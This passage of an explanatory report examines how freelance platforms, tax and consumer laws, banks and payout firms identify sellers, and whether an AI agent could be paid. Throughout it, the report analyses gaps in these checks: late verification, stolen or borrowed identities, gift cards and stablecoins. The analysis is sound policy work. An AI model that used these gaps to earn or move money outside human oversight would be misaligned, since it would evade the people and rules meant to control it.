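Signals like these concern how an account behaves and where its devices are. Upwork can evidently recognise some AI agents this way, since it noticed them trying to log in for clients before it gave them an approved connection. But an honest seller who uses an agent may also look unusual and face more checks than one who doesn't.

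### What triggers a check

Upwork may check new sellers, applicants for US-only jobs, sellers returning after a suspension, and accounts that show a mismatch or other risk. It also re-checks sellers periodically and when it needs to confirm who owns an account. Upwork's *Verify your identity as an Enterprise client* also lists "other reasons that we may deem appropriate" to protect the marketplace. Upwork doesn't publish an earnings level that triggers a request for documents, so one seller might be asked on the first day and another after a year of steady work.

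Upwork's *Know Your Customer (KYC) identity information* says the company runs KYC checks regularly, sometimes without asking the seller for anything, so a seller who has never received a request may still have been checked. The checks are meant to confirm the seller's legal name, birthday, address and tax number. The document doesn't describe the method, but Upwork presumably compares these details with outside records.

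A seller who misses Upwork's seven-day deadline risks a hold on the account and loses any open proposals, with no refund of the Connects spent on them.

Fiverr runs its main check before a seller's first sale, but its descriptions differ on whether the check comes before or after the seller publishes a Gig. According to Fiverr's *How to verify your personal and business information*, new sellers complete verification before they publish anything.

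It also describes a lighter check for sellers who say they use Fiverr outside their main job. They only verify a phone number and add a security question, while sellers who say it is part of their main job have to show an identity document. The distinction comes partly from European consumer law, which treats professional traders differently. Fiverr's other instructions list the identity document for individuals without mentioning this exception, so it is unclear how many new sellers get the lighter check.

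After the phone check, Fiverr may still ask for an identity document if it is worried about an account's safety, if a regulation requires one, or before a seller joins one of its premium programmes. A seller who doesn't provide it within 14 days, twice as long as Upwork allows, loses the ability to sell.

Some companies outside freelancing do tie the check to how much a seller has received. StockX, a resale site, may require individual sellers in the European Economic Area to provide photo identification and proof of address once their total payouts pass certain thresholds, which it doesn't publish (*How do I verify my identity for seller payouts?*). It then pauses all transfers until the seller passes the check, so a seller could receive some money before the check but no more until they pass. PayPal uses a tax threshold in a similar way.

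### Money earned and money withdrawn

A seller whose Upwork account is on hold may be able to keep earning money that they can't withdraw. In a forum post, Ramesh Kumar K (2020) quoted an Upwork help page of the time, under which a hold stopped sellers from withdrawing money or seeking new jobs but did not affect work on existing contracts. Upwork still lets people who sell through an agency work on existing contracts during a hold, according to its page *What happens if an agency member does not verify their identity?*.

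Suppose a seller finishes one $500 website every week and keeps $450 of each payment. The client approves each site at the end of the week, Upwork holds the money for five days, and the seller withdraws it the day it becomes available. At some point Upwork asks for an identity document the seller can't produce and freezes withdrawals just after that week's approval.

| Freeze comes after | Earned so far | Withdrawn, if the seller has taken out each payment | Withdrawn, if the freeze comes before the first withdrawal |
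|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $450 | $0 | $0 |
| 4 weeks | $1,800 | $1,350 | $0 |
| 8 weeks | $3,600 | $3,150 | $0 |
| 26 weeks | $11,700 | $11,250 | $0 |

The last column is zero no matter how long the seller has worked. It applies to sellers who let their balance build up, and to all sellers on platforms that check everyone before the first payout. In serious cases Upwork may return the frozen money to clients, so the seller in the bottom row could lose half a year's income.

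The third column follows a simple rule. If the seller earns *w* a week and has to wait *h* days for each payment, a freeze after *n* weeks leaves them with at most

(*n* − ⌈*h*/7⌉) × *w*,

where ⌈*h*/7⌉ is the waiting period in weeks, rounded up. (If this comes out negative, the seller has withdrawn nothing.) With a five-day wait, one week's income is caught in the freeze. With the ten-day wait on Upwork's hourly contracts it is two weeks' income, or $900. Upwork halves the hourly wait for sellers with its Top Rated badge, so it usually has less of an established seller's money in hand when something goes wrong.

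The waiting period therefore protects the platform against one or two bad jobs, but not against a false seller who has been paid for months. For that, the timing of the check matters far more. Suppose there is a chance *r* that Upwork freezes the account in any given week. The seller withdraws, on average,

*w* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

before the freeze. At 10% a week that is $4,050, and at 50% it is $450. Only when *r* reaches 100% does it fall to zero. A platform that wanted to be sure of paying nobody without a document wouldn't have to check people when they joined. It could check each seller once, at any point before the first withdrawal.

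How much of this applies to an AI agent depends on who is behind it. An unaided agent withdraws nothing in any row, because it can't meet Upwork's tax and payout requirements. An agent using a stolen identity may meet them in the victim's name and then fail when Upwork requires a matching face. It keeps any money it withdrew before then, so a late check helps it considerably. The timing hardly matters if someone willingly lends the agent their identity, because the lender can pass the check whenever Upwork asks. It also hardly matters for a supervised agent, whose owner can pass honestly.

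### Honest sellers and late checks

Many people who open an account presumably never win a job, and a platform that waits until they do spares them a check. But people who fail a late check lose more. If Fiverr rejects an honest person before their first sale, they have lost an afternoon, but if Upwork rejects them after four weeks, they may have done $1,800 worth of work.

Olatunde-Bada S, in *Identity (ID) Verification*, an older post on Upwork's forum, describes a seller who had trouble with a Payoneer card. Upwork then asked the seller to verify again and rejected a digital national ID three times. The seller spent two days getting a paper slip from a government office, but Upwork rejected it as a photocopy, even though it had accepted the same kind of document the first time. This is one person's account, and Upwork's rules do exclude photocopies and temporary paper IDs. But an honest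 seller may have nothing better to show in a country where the official document is a plain printed slip.

Name requirements can also cause problems. Sharma (2023) told the same forum that he legally has no last name, but that Upwork's registration form had required one, so he filled one in. He worried that his profile wouldn't match his documents. A rule against invented names could therefore catch someone who invented a last name only because the form required it.

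A seller can pay to verify early, which reduces the risk of an unwelcome surprise later. Upwork charges 35 Connects for early verification and the badge, equal to three and a half months of a basic member's free allowance. Fiverr charges some newcomers a one-time fee, and also includes the check in *Seller Plus Kickstart*, a $15-a-month subscription for beginners. These charges are a real obstacle for a seller who has no clients, though they are small for someone with regular clients.

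Upwork's appeal figures are a rough guide to how often it suspends people by mistake, though they aren't limited to identity checks or to sellers. In 2024 Upwork suspended 184,914 accounts and received 22,528 appeals. It approved 10,790 appeals against temporary suspensions, about 96% because the user had done what Upwork asked and 4% because Upwork changed its decision. It also approved 4,054 of the 9,894 appeals against permanent suspensions (41%), without giving the reasons.

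Appeals rose nearly fivefold in 2025, to 110,487, and Upwork approved 32,980 of them. Upwork began letting users appeal from a page in their account that year rather than through a support ticket, which may explain much of the rise. An honest seller who knows how to appeal apparently has a fair chance of succeeding. Half of the 2025 appeals took eight hours or less.

### Upwork's figures for 2025

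In its transparency report for 2025, published in February 2026, Upwork says that the number of identity-verified sellers rose by 22% and that proposals from "bad-actor" sellers fell by 82%. It attributes the rise in verified sellers to offering voluntary verification earlier.

Upwork doesn't give the starting point for the 22% growth, so the figure doesn't show what share of its sellers are verified. If the total number of sellers stayed the same over the year, 22% growth could have raised the verified share from 10% to 12.2%, or from 60% to 73.2%. An AI agent would face very different marketplaces in those two cases.

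It's unclear whether "verified" in the 22% figure means having a verification badge or having passed an identity check. Upwork's *I've completed the identity verification process* explains that sellers who pass a check at the company's request don't automatically get the badge and have to buy it with Connects.

The growth also came from sellers who volunteered to be verified. Verifying early can help a seller with a valid passport impress clients, but it risks exposing a seller with a forged one, so the scheme could add many verified sellers without checking many more false ones. It may still help indirectly, because clients could start to avoid sellers without a badge, and Upwork could concentrate its compulsory checks on those sellers.

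The 82% fall is in the number of proposals from bad actors, which could drop even if the number of bad actors stayed the same. If 100 bad sellers each send ten proposals before Upwork removes them, they send 1,000. If Upwork learns to remove them after two, the same 100 sellers send only 200, a fall of 80%. Something like this may have happened, since Upwork said that in 2024 it removed most fraudsters after their first attempt. Faster removal would protect clients and make it harder for a seller who needs weeks on the site before a payment arrives. But Upwork can only count the bad actors it recognises. A seller on a borrowed identity who does good work and draws no complaints would appear in these statistics as an ordinary seller.

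Kelly gives a similar figure, that contacts between legitimate users and bad actors fell by more than 80% over two years, and it has the same limitation. Both numbers also come from the company, with no mention of an outside audit.

Much of Upwork's anti-fraud work targets clients who try to cheat sellers. In 2025 its systems stopped about 553,600 suspected scam jobs, and it now requires high-risk clients to complete extra verification before they can contact sellers. These measures have little relevance to an AI agent trying to get paid for building a website. Upwork's new detection of unauthorised bots is more relevant, but the company doesn't report how many bots it found, how many belonged to sellers, or how often a detection led to an identity check.

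## Tax and consumer laws that make platforms identify sellers

Upwork largely decides when to ask a seller for a passport, but tax law gives it less choice about asking for taxpayer numbers. The United States and the European Union want to know who earns money through platforms so they can tax that income. EU consumer law also requires some platforms to identify professional traders.

If a seller won't give a tax number, US federal law generally still lets the platform pay them, though the platform may have to send part of the money to the IRS. EU law eventually requires the platform to close the account or hold the money. Upwork blocks withdrawals in both the US and the EU, so for an American seller the obstacle is mostly Upwork's own policy.

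### What sellers certify on Forms W-9 and W-8BEN

American sellers must certify under penalties of perjury that the taxpayer identification number on their Form W-9 is correct (IRS, *Backup withholding*). US citizens and resident aliens file a W-9 even if they live abroad (Upwork, *How to complete Form W-8BEN or W-8BEN-E*).

The IRS can check the name and number against its own records, through a matching service it offers to payers or after the platform files a return. An invented number should fail this check, but somebody else's real name and number will pass.

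Most sellers outside the United States sign Form W-8BEN instead. The IRS's *Instructions for Form W-8BEN* (2021) describe it as a certificate of the "beneficial owner" of the income, meaning the person the income really belongs to. Foreigners owe 30% tax on income from American sources, but Dilling, writing for the freelance platform Worksome, explains that the IRS treats pay for services as coming from wherever the person does the work. A designer in Nairobi therefore owes none of this tax on a job for an American client, though Worksome still won't pay the designer until it has the form.

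This rule assumes a human worker. If the designer's AI agent runs on a server in Virginia, someone could argue that part of the work happens in the United States. But the designer still provides the service, so the IRS would probably look at where the designer is.

The certificate of ownership may also matter when someone lends out their name. If another person runs the account and receives 90% of the money, the lender is probably signing a false statement. But if the signer owns the account and no other person controls the AI agent, the statement may well be true, because an AI agent can't own income and the money legally belongs to the signer.

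The W-8BEN is a weaker check than the W-9. The IRS can check an American taxpayer number against its records, but it presumably has no comparable list of Kenyan or Ukrainian taxpayers. Unless the platform checks the details some other way, it is mostly relying on the seller's signed statement that they are true.

### When US law requires reporting and withholding

In the United States, platforms and payment companies that pass money from buyers to sellers report it on Form 1099-K, while a business that pays a contractor itself uses Form 1099-NEC. Upwork's *Tax Forms for Clients* tells clients not to file a 1099 for independent contractors they pay through the site. Toptal contracts with its sellers directly, so it presumably uses Form 1099-NEC for American ones.

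A platform has to file a 1099-K only if it pays a seller more than $20,000 in a year across more than 200 transactions, as the IRS (2025) confirmed. Congress cut this threshold to $600 in 2021, but the IRS delayed the change, and in July 2025 Congress restored the old threshold retroactively.

A seller who completes one $500 website a week grosses $26,000 a year from 52 payments, so no federal 1099-K is required. If each website counts as one transaction, the seller would have to build 201 of them, worth $100,500, before Upwork had to report anything. An AI agent selling $100 logos would reach both thresholds with 201 sales, worth $20,100.

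The threshold for Form 1099-NEC rose from $600, a figure set in 1954, to $2,000 in 2026, and will rise with inflation from 2027. According to the IRS's *Increase in Threshold for Requiring Information Reporting with Respect to Certain Payees* (2026), businesses filed 18.8 million of these forms for 2024 with amounts between the two thresholds. The IRS will therefore have far fewer reports of small payments to compare with people's tax returns.

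If a payee gives no valid taxpayer identification number, the payer may have to withhold 24% of the payment and send it to the IRS, which is called backup withholding. For platforms that file 1099-Ks, it now starts only when a seller passes both thresholds. According to KPMG's *Final regulations* (2026), the tax authorities finalized this rule on 7 August 2026, adopting a January proposal without change.

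The IRS's proposal, *Backup Withholding on Third Party Network Transactions* (2026), gives a hypothetical example of a seller who never provides a taxpayer identification number. The table below adds to this example the amounts withheld at 24%, ignoring the platform's fees and assuming that all payments in 2026 are equal.

| Year | Payments | Total | Tax withheld | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
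| 2026 | 201 | $20,000.01 | About $24 | About $19,976 |
| 2027 | 199 | $18,000 | $4,320 | $13,680 |
| 2028 | 4 | $2,000 | $480 | $1,520 |
| 2029 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2030 | 199 | $18,000 | $0 | $18,000 |

In the first year, withholding applies only to the 201st payment, the one that takes the seller past both thresholds. If any payments are subject to these rules in one year, every payment in the next year is too, however small. This carryover ends if a year passes without payments.

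The law on its own would let an unidentified seller collect almost all of the first $20,000. An honest seller can later claim the withheld tax as a credit on a tax return. An unaided agent has no way to file one, so it would lose the withheld 24% but could keep the rest.

### Why platforms block the whole payment

A large American company can treat a missing tax form as a reason to withhold tax rather than refuse payment. In its *FAQ* for partners who sell books through its Play store, Google said that in February 2024 it would release earnings that had been on hold since 2021 for lack of a valid tax form, and would withhold up to 30%. These partners may have identified themselves to Google in other ways.

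In 2022 Upwork told sellers outside the United States who hadn't submitted a new W-8BEN that it would have to withhold 30% of their future earnings and couldn't refund money already sent to the IRS. For American sellers it now blocks withdrawals as well, and its help pages don't mention the $20,000 and 200-transaction thresholds for withholding.

Before it closed, Amazon Mechanical Turk was stricter still and didn't let workers do any tasks until they had given their tax information. Workers in the United States had to register with Amazon Payments, which also checked their identity.

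Platforms probably block withdrawals instead of withholding tax because this avoids most of the administrative work and gives the seller a strong reason to answer. A platform that withholds tax has to calculate it, send it to the IRS and file a return. It must also report the seller's payments even if they are below the usual thresholds, according to the accounting firm RSM. If it fails to withhold when it should, it may owe the tax itself.

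PayPal can place a tax hold on sellers who aren't American taxpayers once they pass $20,000 and 200 payments in a year. It releases the money when they certify their foreign status, and they have to renew the certificate every three years.

An unaided agent therefore seems unable to get paid through Upwork, but federal tax law is not the main reason. A platform could pay unidentified sellers small sums without breaking the backup withholding rules. The sellers would still need somewhere to receive the money, though, and banks have their own identification rules.

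### DAC7 and the OECD model rules

EU law goes further. DAC7, a 2021 change to the EU's rules on cooperation between tax authorities, has applied to platforms since January 2023. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a platform must collect these details from each seller it has to report:

- An individual gives their name, main address, date of birth, any TIN and the country that issued it, and a VAT number if they have one. Someone without a TIN gives their place of birth.
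- A company or other entity gives its legal name, registered address, TIN and business registration number, along with any VAT number and details of certain branches in the EU.

The platform has to decide whether these details are reliable, using its own records and any free online service that the EU or a member state provides for checking TINs or VAT numbers. The law doesn't normally require it to ask for a passport. But if a tax authority's query about a seller gives it reason to think something is wrong, it must request further evidence, such as an identity document or a certificate of tax residence.

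If a seller hasn't provided the details after two reminders and at least 60 days, the platform must either close the account and prevent the seller from registering again, or withhold payment until the seller provides them.

DAC7 gives the platform until 31 December to complete its checks on that year's sellers, so it could let someone who joined in January work for months before asking for their details. Even if it asked on the first day, the seller who builds a website each week could withdraw about $3,150 in the first eight weeks. DAC7 doesn't require the platform to hold that money.

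Some of the companies' policies are again stricter. Upwork's *Report income as a freelancer in the EU (Form DAC7)* says it verifies sellers' TINs and may hold withdrawals if a number is missing or invalid. Fiverr's *Tax Regulations for Canada, Australia, and the European Union* gives EU sellers 60 days to complete the form, after which Fiverr may suspend the account and block withdrawals. Fiverr's staff review the details and tell the seller whether they approved them. Malt's *About the DAC7* says the French freelance platform suspends an account after two reminders and restores it once the seller responds.

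DAC7 exempts platforms from reporting people who sell goods fewer than 30 times a year for no more than €2,000 in total. The exemption doesn't cover services, so platforms have to report freelancers' income from the first euro.

By 31 January the platform reports the previous year's earnings, quarter by quarter, together with the fees it charged and the number of jobs. It generally also reports which account received the money and, if it knows, the account holder's name when this differs from the seller's. Malt doesn't report the account for German residents. Where accounts are reported, tax authorities can see patterns that a single platform can't, for example one bank account receiving pay for several sellers on different sites, but they may not look for them.

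The DAC7 directive defines a seller as "either an individual or an Entity", and an entity as a legal person or an arrangement such as a trust. An unaided AI agent is neither, so DAC7, taken literally, would impose no duty on a platform that paid one. But a platform that expects every user to be a person or a company would treat the agent as a seller who hadn't filled in the form.

Supervised agents raise a similar problem, because DAC7 defines a personal service as work performed by "one or more individuals". If an agent builds a whole website and its owner only says "yes" a few times, it is debatable whether an individual did the work. Tax authorities would presumably treat the agent as the owner's tool and expect the platform to report the income.

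DAC7 is the EU's legal version of model rules from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that coordinates tax policy. Other countries can adopt the same rules and exchange the information reported under them. Malt says the United Kingdom began collecting data in 2024, with the first reports due in January 2025. Ireland's tax authority, Revenue, has agreements under the model rules with the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, so platforms that report in Ireland must include sellers who live in those countries.

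Fiverr also requires its DAC7 form from sellers in Canada and Australia, who get 67 days instead of 60. A seller in Canada may therefore have to meet much the same requirements as one in France, while a seller in the US fills out the American forms.

### Consumer laws on traders

The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms identify traders to protect buyers rather than tax revenue. Article 30 applies to platforms where consumers can contract with traders, meaning people or firms acting in the course of business. According to Ireland's consumer regulator, the CCPC, these platforms must collect a trader's contact details, a copy of an identity document, payment account details and any trade register entry. The trader must also promise to offer only products or services that comply with EU law.

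Article 30 requires an identity document, which DAC7 normally doesn't. The platform must make "best efforts" to check the information before the trader can use its service, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. It can use free official databases or ask for supporting documents, and the trader is liable if the information is wrong. If a trader doesn't correct information that the platform has reason to doubt, the platform must suspend the trader.

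Fiverr cites this law as one reason for its identity checks and relies on sellers to say whether they are traders. Sellers who say Fiverr is a sideline may need only the lighter phone check, but those with an active team account must verify as traders. EU consumers may then be able to see a trader's name, address, phone number and email.

That could help expose a stolen identity, since a suspicious client would have a real person to contact. But it wouldn't stop an agent whose owner signs up honestly, because Article 30 requires platforms to identify the trader but not the tools the trader uses.

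The nearest American equivalent, the INFORM Consumers Act, has applied since June 2023. Online marketplaces must collect and verify the bank details, tax number and contact information of high-volume sellers, and suspend those who don't provide them. A seller counts as high-volume after at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year.

However, only sales of new or unused consumer products count towards these figures, and the Act defines a consumer product as a physical item for personal or household use. Websites, translations and business advice don't qualify, so most freelancers are outside the Act however much they earn. A seller who shipped hundreds of printed mugs could be covered.

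### A seller who earns $1,500 a year

Suppose two people each build three $500 websites a year through Upwork and earn nothing else there. One lives in the United States and the other in an EU country.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Must the platform report the $1,500? | Not to the IRS, but some states require it | Yes |
| What does tax law require if the seller gives no tax details? | No withholding at this level | Two reminders, then a closed account or withheld payment |
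| What does Upwork do? | Blocks withdrawals | May hold withdrawals |

The American seller is far below both federal thresholds. At the state level, RSM reports that Massachusetts and Maryland require platforms to report payments starting at $600 and New Jersey at $1,000, so payment for the same three websites could be reported in one state but not in another.

A single client who paid the American seller directly for all three websites would be below the $2,000 threshold for Form 1099-NEC. Before 2026, that client would have had to report the payments.

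The platform reports the EU seller's income to the tax authority, along with a name, address, TIN and usually a bank account. Someone who sold three sofas for the same amount would be exempt.

Both sellers may still owe tax even if the platform reports nothing. But the backup withholding rules would allow an unidentified American seller who earned $1,500 to receive the full amount. Upwork won't release the money without a valid TIN, and that policy does more to identify this seller than the federal rules do.

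### A genuine number that belongs to someone else

The tax checks are weakest against a seller who uses someone else's real name and matching tax number. The American comparison can confirm that a Social Security number belongs to Jane Smith, but not that she opened the account. Some European checks establish less. Fiverr sends sellers to an online tool that checks whether a TIN is valid and correctly formatted, not who is using it.

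A tax identification number (TIN) may be easier to check when it also appears on an identity document. A platform that has a picture of the document can compare the two numbers, though someone using another person's number and document would still pass. Malt lists the identity card as a place to find the TIN in Belgium, Estonia and Portugal, among other countries. In Germany, it directs individuals to a letter from the tax authority instead.

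A tax authority has another chance to notice a misused identity after the year ends, when it can compare the platform's report with the named person's tax return. If Jane Smith's return leaves out income the platform reported under her tax number, the authority may ask her about it, and she can then say that she never worked on Upwork.

Under DAC7, a payment made in early January 2026 may not appear in a report until 31 January 2027, almost thirteen months later. In the United States, most people file their returns for 2026 by mid-April 2027, so the IRS could hardly finish comparing those returns with reported payments before then. By the end of 2026, a seller who had built one website a week since January could already have withdrawn about $22,950.

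The real owner of the number may not get an early warning either. DAC7 requires the platform to send each seller a copy of what it reports, but Upwork emails sellers when the form is ready, and the email address on the account probably belongs to whoever opened it. A platform could therefore file a correct report under a stolen identity without the victim ever seeing the copy.

Small American sellers may avoid even this late comparison. If a seller using a stolen number stays below the federal thresholds and lives in a state without lower ones, the platform doesn't have to report the seller, so the IRS has nothing to compare. This would include the seller who builds a website every week. DAC7 should reveal more of these cases because it has no minimum for services.

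There don't seem to be public figures on how often tax authorities catch this kind of misuse. The victims' false tax liabilities in the Didenko case show that it can be discovered, but also suggest that the checks had failed.

Someone who willingly lends out their account is even harder to detect. If Jane Smith lends her account to an AI agent and declares all the income, her tax return matches the platform's report, so the tax authority has no reason to investigate.

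Reporting may, however, raise the price of using her name. Suppose she keeps 10% of each $450 payout, or $45, and passes on the rest. At a hypothetical tax rate of 20%, she would owe $90 on the full payout, twice what she kept. If she could deduct the money she passed on, she would owe only $9, but she might have to explain who received it and why.

She would therefore want a share of more than 20%, or have to leave the income off her return and hope nobody noticed. By comparison, the American helpers in the North Korean cases received between about 5% and 14%. Leaving the income out is riskier in the EU, where the platform reports all of it, than in most of the United States, where the IRS might never hear about it.

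## Bank accounts and payout companies as the last check

A bank has to identify its customer before it opens the account that receives a seller's earnings, whereas tax authorities usually compare names months after the seller has withdrawn the money. An unaided AI agent has no legal name to give, so the bank's check is probably the hardest requirement for it to meet.

Some sellers aren't paid directly into a bank account, though. The $500 for a website passes through several firms, and the law doesn't require the same checks from each.

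### Who handles the $500

If the client pays by card, a network such as Visa carries the payment from the client's bank to the bank that collects it for Upwork. Upwork's escrow company holds the $500 until the client approves the website. If the fee is 10%, $450 then goes to the seller's bank or to a payout company such as PayPal or Payoneer.

| Firm | Its part in the job | Usual US licence | Whom it identifies |
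|---|---|---|---|
| Client's bank | Pays the $500 | Bank charter | The client |
| Card network | Carries the payment between banks | Not a bank | Neither client nor seller |
| Upwork and its escrow company | Hold the $500 | Californian internet escrow licence | The seller, partly by choice |
| PayPal or Payoneer | May receive the $450 | State money-transmitter licences | Its own account holder |
| Seller's bank | Receives the $450 | Bank charter | The seller |

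In its annual report for 2025, Upwork describes its anti-money-laundering programme as voluntary. It adds that it may one day need licences as a money transmitter in the United States or as a payment institution in Europe. Elsewhere, Upwork cites a government KYC programme as a reason for checking sellers. Both statements could be true if the legal duty falls mainly on the banks and payment companies that Upwork works with, and those companies expect Upwork to check sellers too.

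Escrow.com holds some of Freelancer.com's milestone payments under the *Terms of Using the Escrow Platform (Californian Residents)*, and it has more licences for similar work. Its list for the United States includes escrow licences in California and Arizona and money-transmitter licences in Alabama, Alaska, Arkansas and Colorado.

Most American states license firms that move other people's money, but they allow exceptions. California exempts an "agent of payee", a firm that collects money for the seller under a contract that treats the client's debt as paid once the firm has the money. The boundaries of such exemptions aren't obvious even to specialists. The California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation's *Opinion Letter Agent of Payee exemption* (2021) answers a licensed money transmitter that had asked how the exemptions applied to four of its clients.

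Amazon Mechanical Turk used a similar arrangement. Workers appointed Amazon Payments to receive their pay for prepaid tasks, and once it received the money, the client owed nothing more, even if Amazon Payments never passed the money on. This protects clients from paying twice, but it doesn't establish who the worker is.

### What an American bank must ask

The main American rule is in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, part of the government's online collection of federal regulations. Before it opens an account, a bank generally has to obtain at least four details:

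- a name
- a date of birth, if the customer is an individual
- a street address, with some exceptions for people who don't have one
- an identification number, which for an American is a taxpayer number and for a foreigner can be a passport number

The bank must then check enough to form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. It can look at documents, compare the details with a credit bureau or public database, ask other banks for references, or combine these methods.

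Comparing a customer's details with outside records is therefore only one of a bank's options. The rule also lets a bank rely on documents such as a passport or driving licence, so it may not always detect an invented customer. If the bank sees only a picture of the document, its check has much the same weaknesses as a platform's. However, a bank that uses methods other than documents must have procedures for customers who never appear in person, so someone who opens an account online will probably face more than a check of a picture.

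The rule also lets the bank finish verifying the customer within a reasonable time after the account opens. The bank decides how the customer may use the account in the meantime, and when to close it if the checks fail. A customer with a false identity might therefore have a working account for a while, though how much money could pass through it depends on the bank.

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for American bank examiners, covers accounts that an agent, in the older legal sense of a representative, opens for another person. The bank must identify the person being represented. So if an AI agent fills in the form for its owner, the owner is the customer.

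The reverse case, in which a woman opens an account to hold an AI agent's earnings, is harder. If nobody else runs the agent, she is the customer and can pass the bank's checks honestly, because the bank has no second person to identify. If someone else runs the agent and the account is really for them, the bank should identify that person, but it would first have to learn about them.

American bank rules also cover only part of the freelance market. Upwork handled about $4.0 billion of business in 2025, and about a quarter of it came from sellers in the United States. Most of the other sellers presumably withdraw to banks or payout companies that follow another country's rules.

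### Money transmitters and the European rules

Firms such as Payoneer usually operate in the United States as money transmitters, which have looser duties than banks. Federal rules require them to run an anti-money-laundering programme with procedures for verifying customers' identities, but don't require them to collect the four details that banks must collect for every account. They have more specific duties to record and verify identities for transfers of $3,000 or more, which is well above a $450 payout. The checks an American payout company makes on a small seller therefore depend a good deal on its own policy, its state regulators and the banks it uses.

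The European Union treats banks and payout companies more alike. Under its money-laundering directive, banks, payment institutions and firms that issue electronic money must all identify a customer when they begin a business relationship, and verify the identity from a reliable and independent source. If the customer is a company, they must also identify its beneficial owner. A new EU regulation, which applies from July 2027, specifies the details they must collect from an individual, including full name, place and date of birth, nationality and address.

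In Europe, an unaided agent would therefore gain little by opening an account with a payout company instead of a bank. In the United States, the payout company has more discretion, but it must still have some way to verify its customers.

### What the payout companies require

The available routes lead back to a fairly small number of companies.

| Route | Platform | Fee the platform lists | Who holds the seller's account |
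|---|---|---|---|
| Local bank outside the US | Upwork | $0.99 | The bank |
| US dollar wire | Upwork | $50 | The bank |
| Instant Pay, US only | Upwork | $2 | The bank that issued the card |
| M-Pesa, Kenya only | Upwork | Not given | The mobile-money service |
| PayPal | Both | $0 on Fiverr | PayPal |
| Payoneer balance | Both | $3 on Fiverr | Payoneer |
| Bank transfer through Payoneer | Fiverr | $1 | The bank, with Payoneer in between |

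New sellers on Fiverr can withdraw money only through PayPal or Payoneer, because Fiverr stopped offering its own payment card to new sellers in 2022. If both companies reject a new seller, that seller can't withdraw anything from Fiverr.

Payoneer normally asks an individual for a name, date of birth, address and the number of a government document, and it may ask for copies. Approval can take 72 hours, according to Payoneer's *Getting paid on Fiverr*. PayPal asks for less when someone opens an account, but it can limit the account until it confirms the holder's identity. According to Fiverr's *Setting up PayPal as a payout method*, Fiverr accepts only verified PayPal accounts, and a seller can verify one by confirming a bank account with PayPal.

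Wise, a money-transfer company, can also receive Upwork earnings. Wise's *How to Withdraw Your Upwork Earnings in the Philippines (2025)* (2025) tells sellers to use a Wise Business account, which they can select after Upwork verifies their tax details. Wise normally asks business customers for the owner's identity document and business details, so a freelancer who chooses Wise faces another identity check.

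Payout companies matter most when the platform no longer trusts a seller. Fiverr tells sellers whose accounts it has permanently disabled that they will receive a single-use withdrawal link after 90 days. A banned seller may therefore still be able to collect their money, and the payout company could be the last firm able to block the payment.

Neither platform can recall a withdrawal once it has started. The instant option leaves especially little time to notice a problem. Visa, whose network carries the payment, says it sends money to a debit card within 30 minutes. But Upwork holds the money for five days first, so most of the time for catching fraud comes before the transfer.

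Honest sellers sometimes fail the name match too. In a thread on Upwork's forum, Andrea G (2024) told sellers to allow up to four business days for a review of mismatched names. Later that month, a seller, Abby W, replied that a PayPal account, a bank account and a debit card had all produced the mismatch error, although each had the correct name. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but a four-day wait could be hard on a seller who expects to be paid that week.

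### Several checks that rest on one

When a Fiverr seller withdraws through PayPal, the checks by Fiverr, PayPal and the bank are not fully independent. Fiverr requires a verified PayPal account, PayPal can verify an account by confirming a bank account, and the bank may have identified its customer years earlier.

PayPal and Fiverr probably catch some people whom the bank missed, since PayPal has its own duty to verify customers and Fiverr often asks for an identity document. They would catch none of these people if they simply accepted the bank's conclusion.

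Federal rules similarly let a bank avoid repeating identity checks. Wolters Kluwer's *"Customer Identification Program" or CIP* explains that an existing account holder doesn't count as a new customer under the rule if the bank reasonably believes it knows who they are. One good check can therefore cover every later account that person opens at the bank, including one for an AI agent's earnings.

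A bank may also rely on another financial institution's check under three conditions. The reliance must be reasonable. The other institution must be subject to federal anti-money-laundering rules and be regulated by a "Federal functional regulator", a term that covers the federal bank, securities and futures regulators. A contract must also require it to certify every year that it is carrying out its anti-money-laundering programme and will perform the checks.

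Upwork has no such regulator, and a money transmitter licensed by the states generally doesn't either. Under this provision, a bank therefore can't accept an Upwork verification badge or a Payoneer approval in place of its own check. More often, platforms and payout companies rely on the banks.

One sound bank check can block an unaided agent from every route that ends in a bank account. But when an agent uses a borrowed identity, a willing person with an ordinary bank account may already have passed the bank check that the other checks rely on. Didenko's customers could skip even that step, because he supplied their payout accounts.

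### Payment without a bank account

Some sellers don't need a bank. M-Pesa lets people in Kenya keep money in an account tied to their phone number, but they need an identity document to register. Sellers can also use a Payoneer balance without transferring it to a bank, though Payoneer still has to verify its customers' identities.

Upwork and Fiverr also let sellers spend some of their earnings on the site. Upwork lets them keep a reserve for Connects or a membership. Fiverr lets sellers use their earnings for purchases even if they haven't added a payout method.

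An agent with $400 on Fiverr could in principle use it to hire a designer or a translator there, so it would in effect have been paid even though no money left the platform. An unaided agent would first have to get past Fiverr's tax questions and its identity check, which normally comes before the first sale. If it did, the payout companies' checks wouldn't affect what it could buy on Fiverr.

Amazon Mechanical Turk could pay workers into an American bank account or in Amazon gift cards. *Managed by code* (2023), a report by the Mechanical Turk worker organisation Turkopticon, describes workers who could receive only gift cards, apparently because of the country they lived in.

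One of them, who had completed more than 210,000 approved tasks, lived outside the United States but had an American bank account, and had been waiting since about 2016 for permission to use it. To turn the cards into money, the worker looked for relatives and friends who wanted something from Amazon, bought it for them and took cash in return.

When Amazon pays a worker with a gift card, no bank is involved, so Amazon is the only company checking the worker. Amazon had apparently not validated all its international workers by early 2020, so some of those it paid in gift cards may have faced relatively few checks. Gift cards would have been a more promising way for an AI agent to get paid than bank transfers, but it could have used them only for shopping unless it had somebody to resell the goods.

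### Stablecoins

A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Crypto wallets need no identity check, so a seller paid in stablecoins could in theory avoid both the bank and the payout company.

Neither Upwork nor Fiverr lists stablecoins among its payout methods. The clearest mainstream example of stablecoin payouts is Remote, a company that handles payroll for firms with workers abroad. It began offering payouts in the stablecoin USDC through Stripe in December 2024. The option was meant for contractors whom a client had already engaged by name, rather than strangers signing up on an open marketplace.

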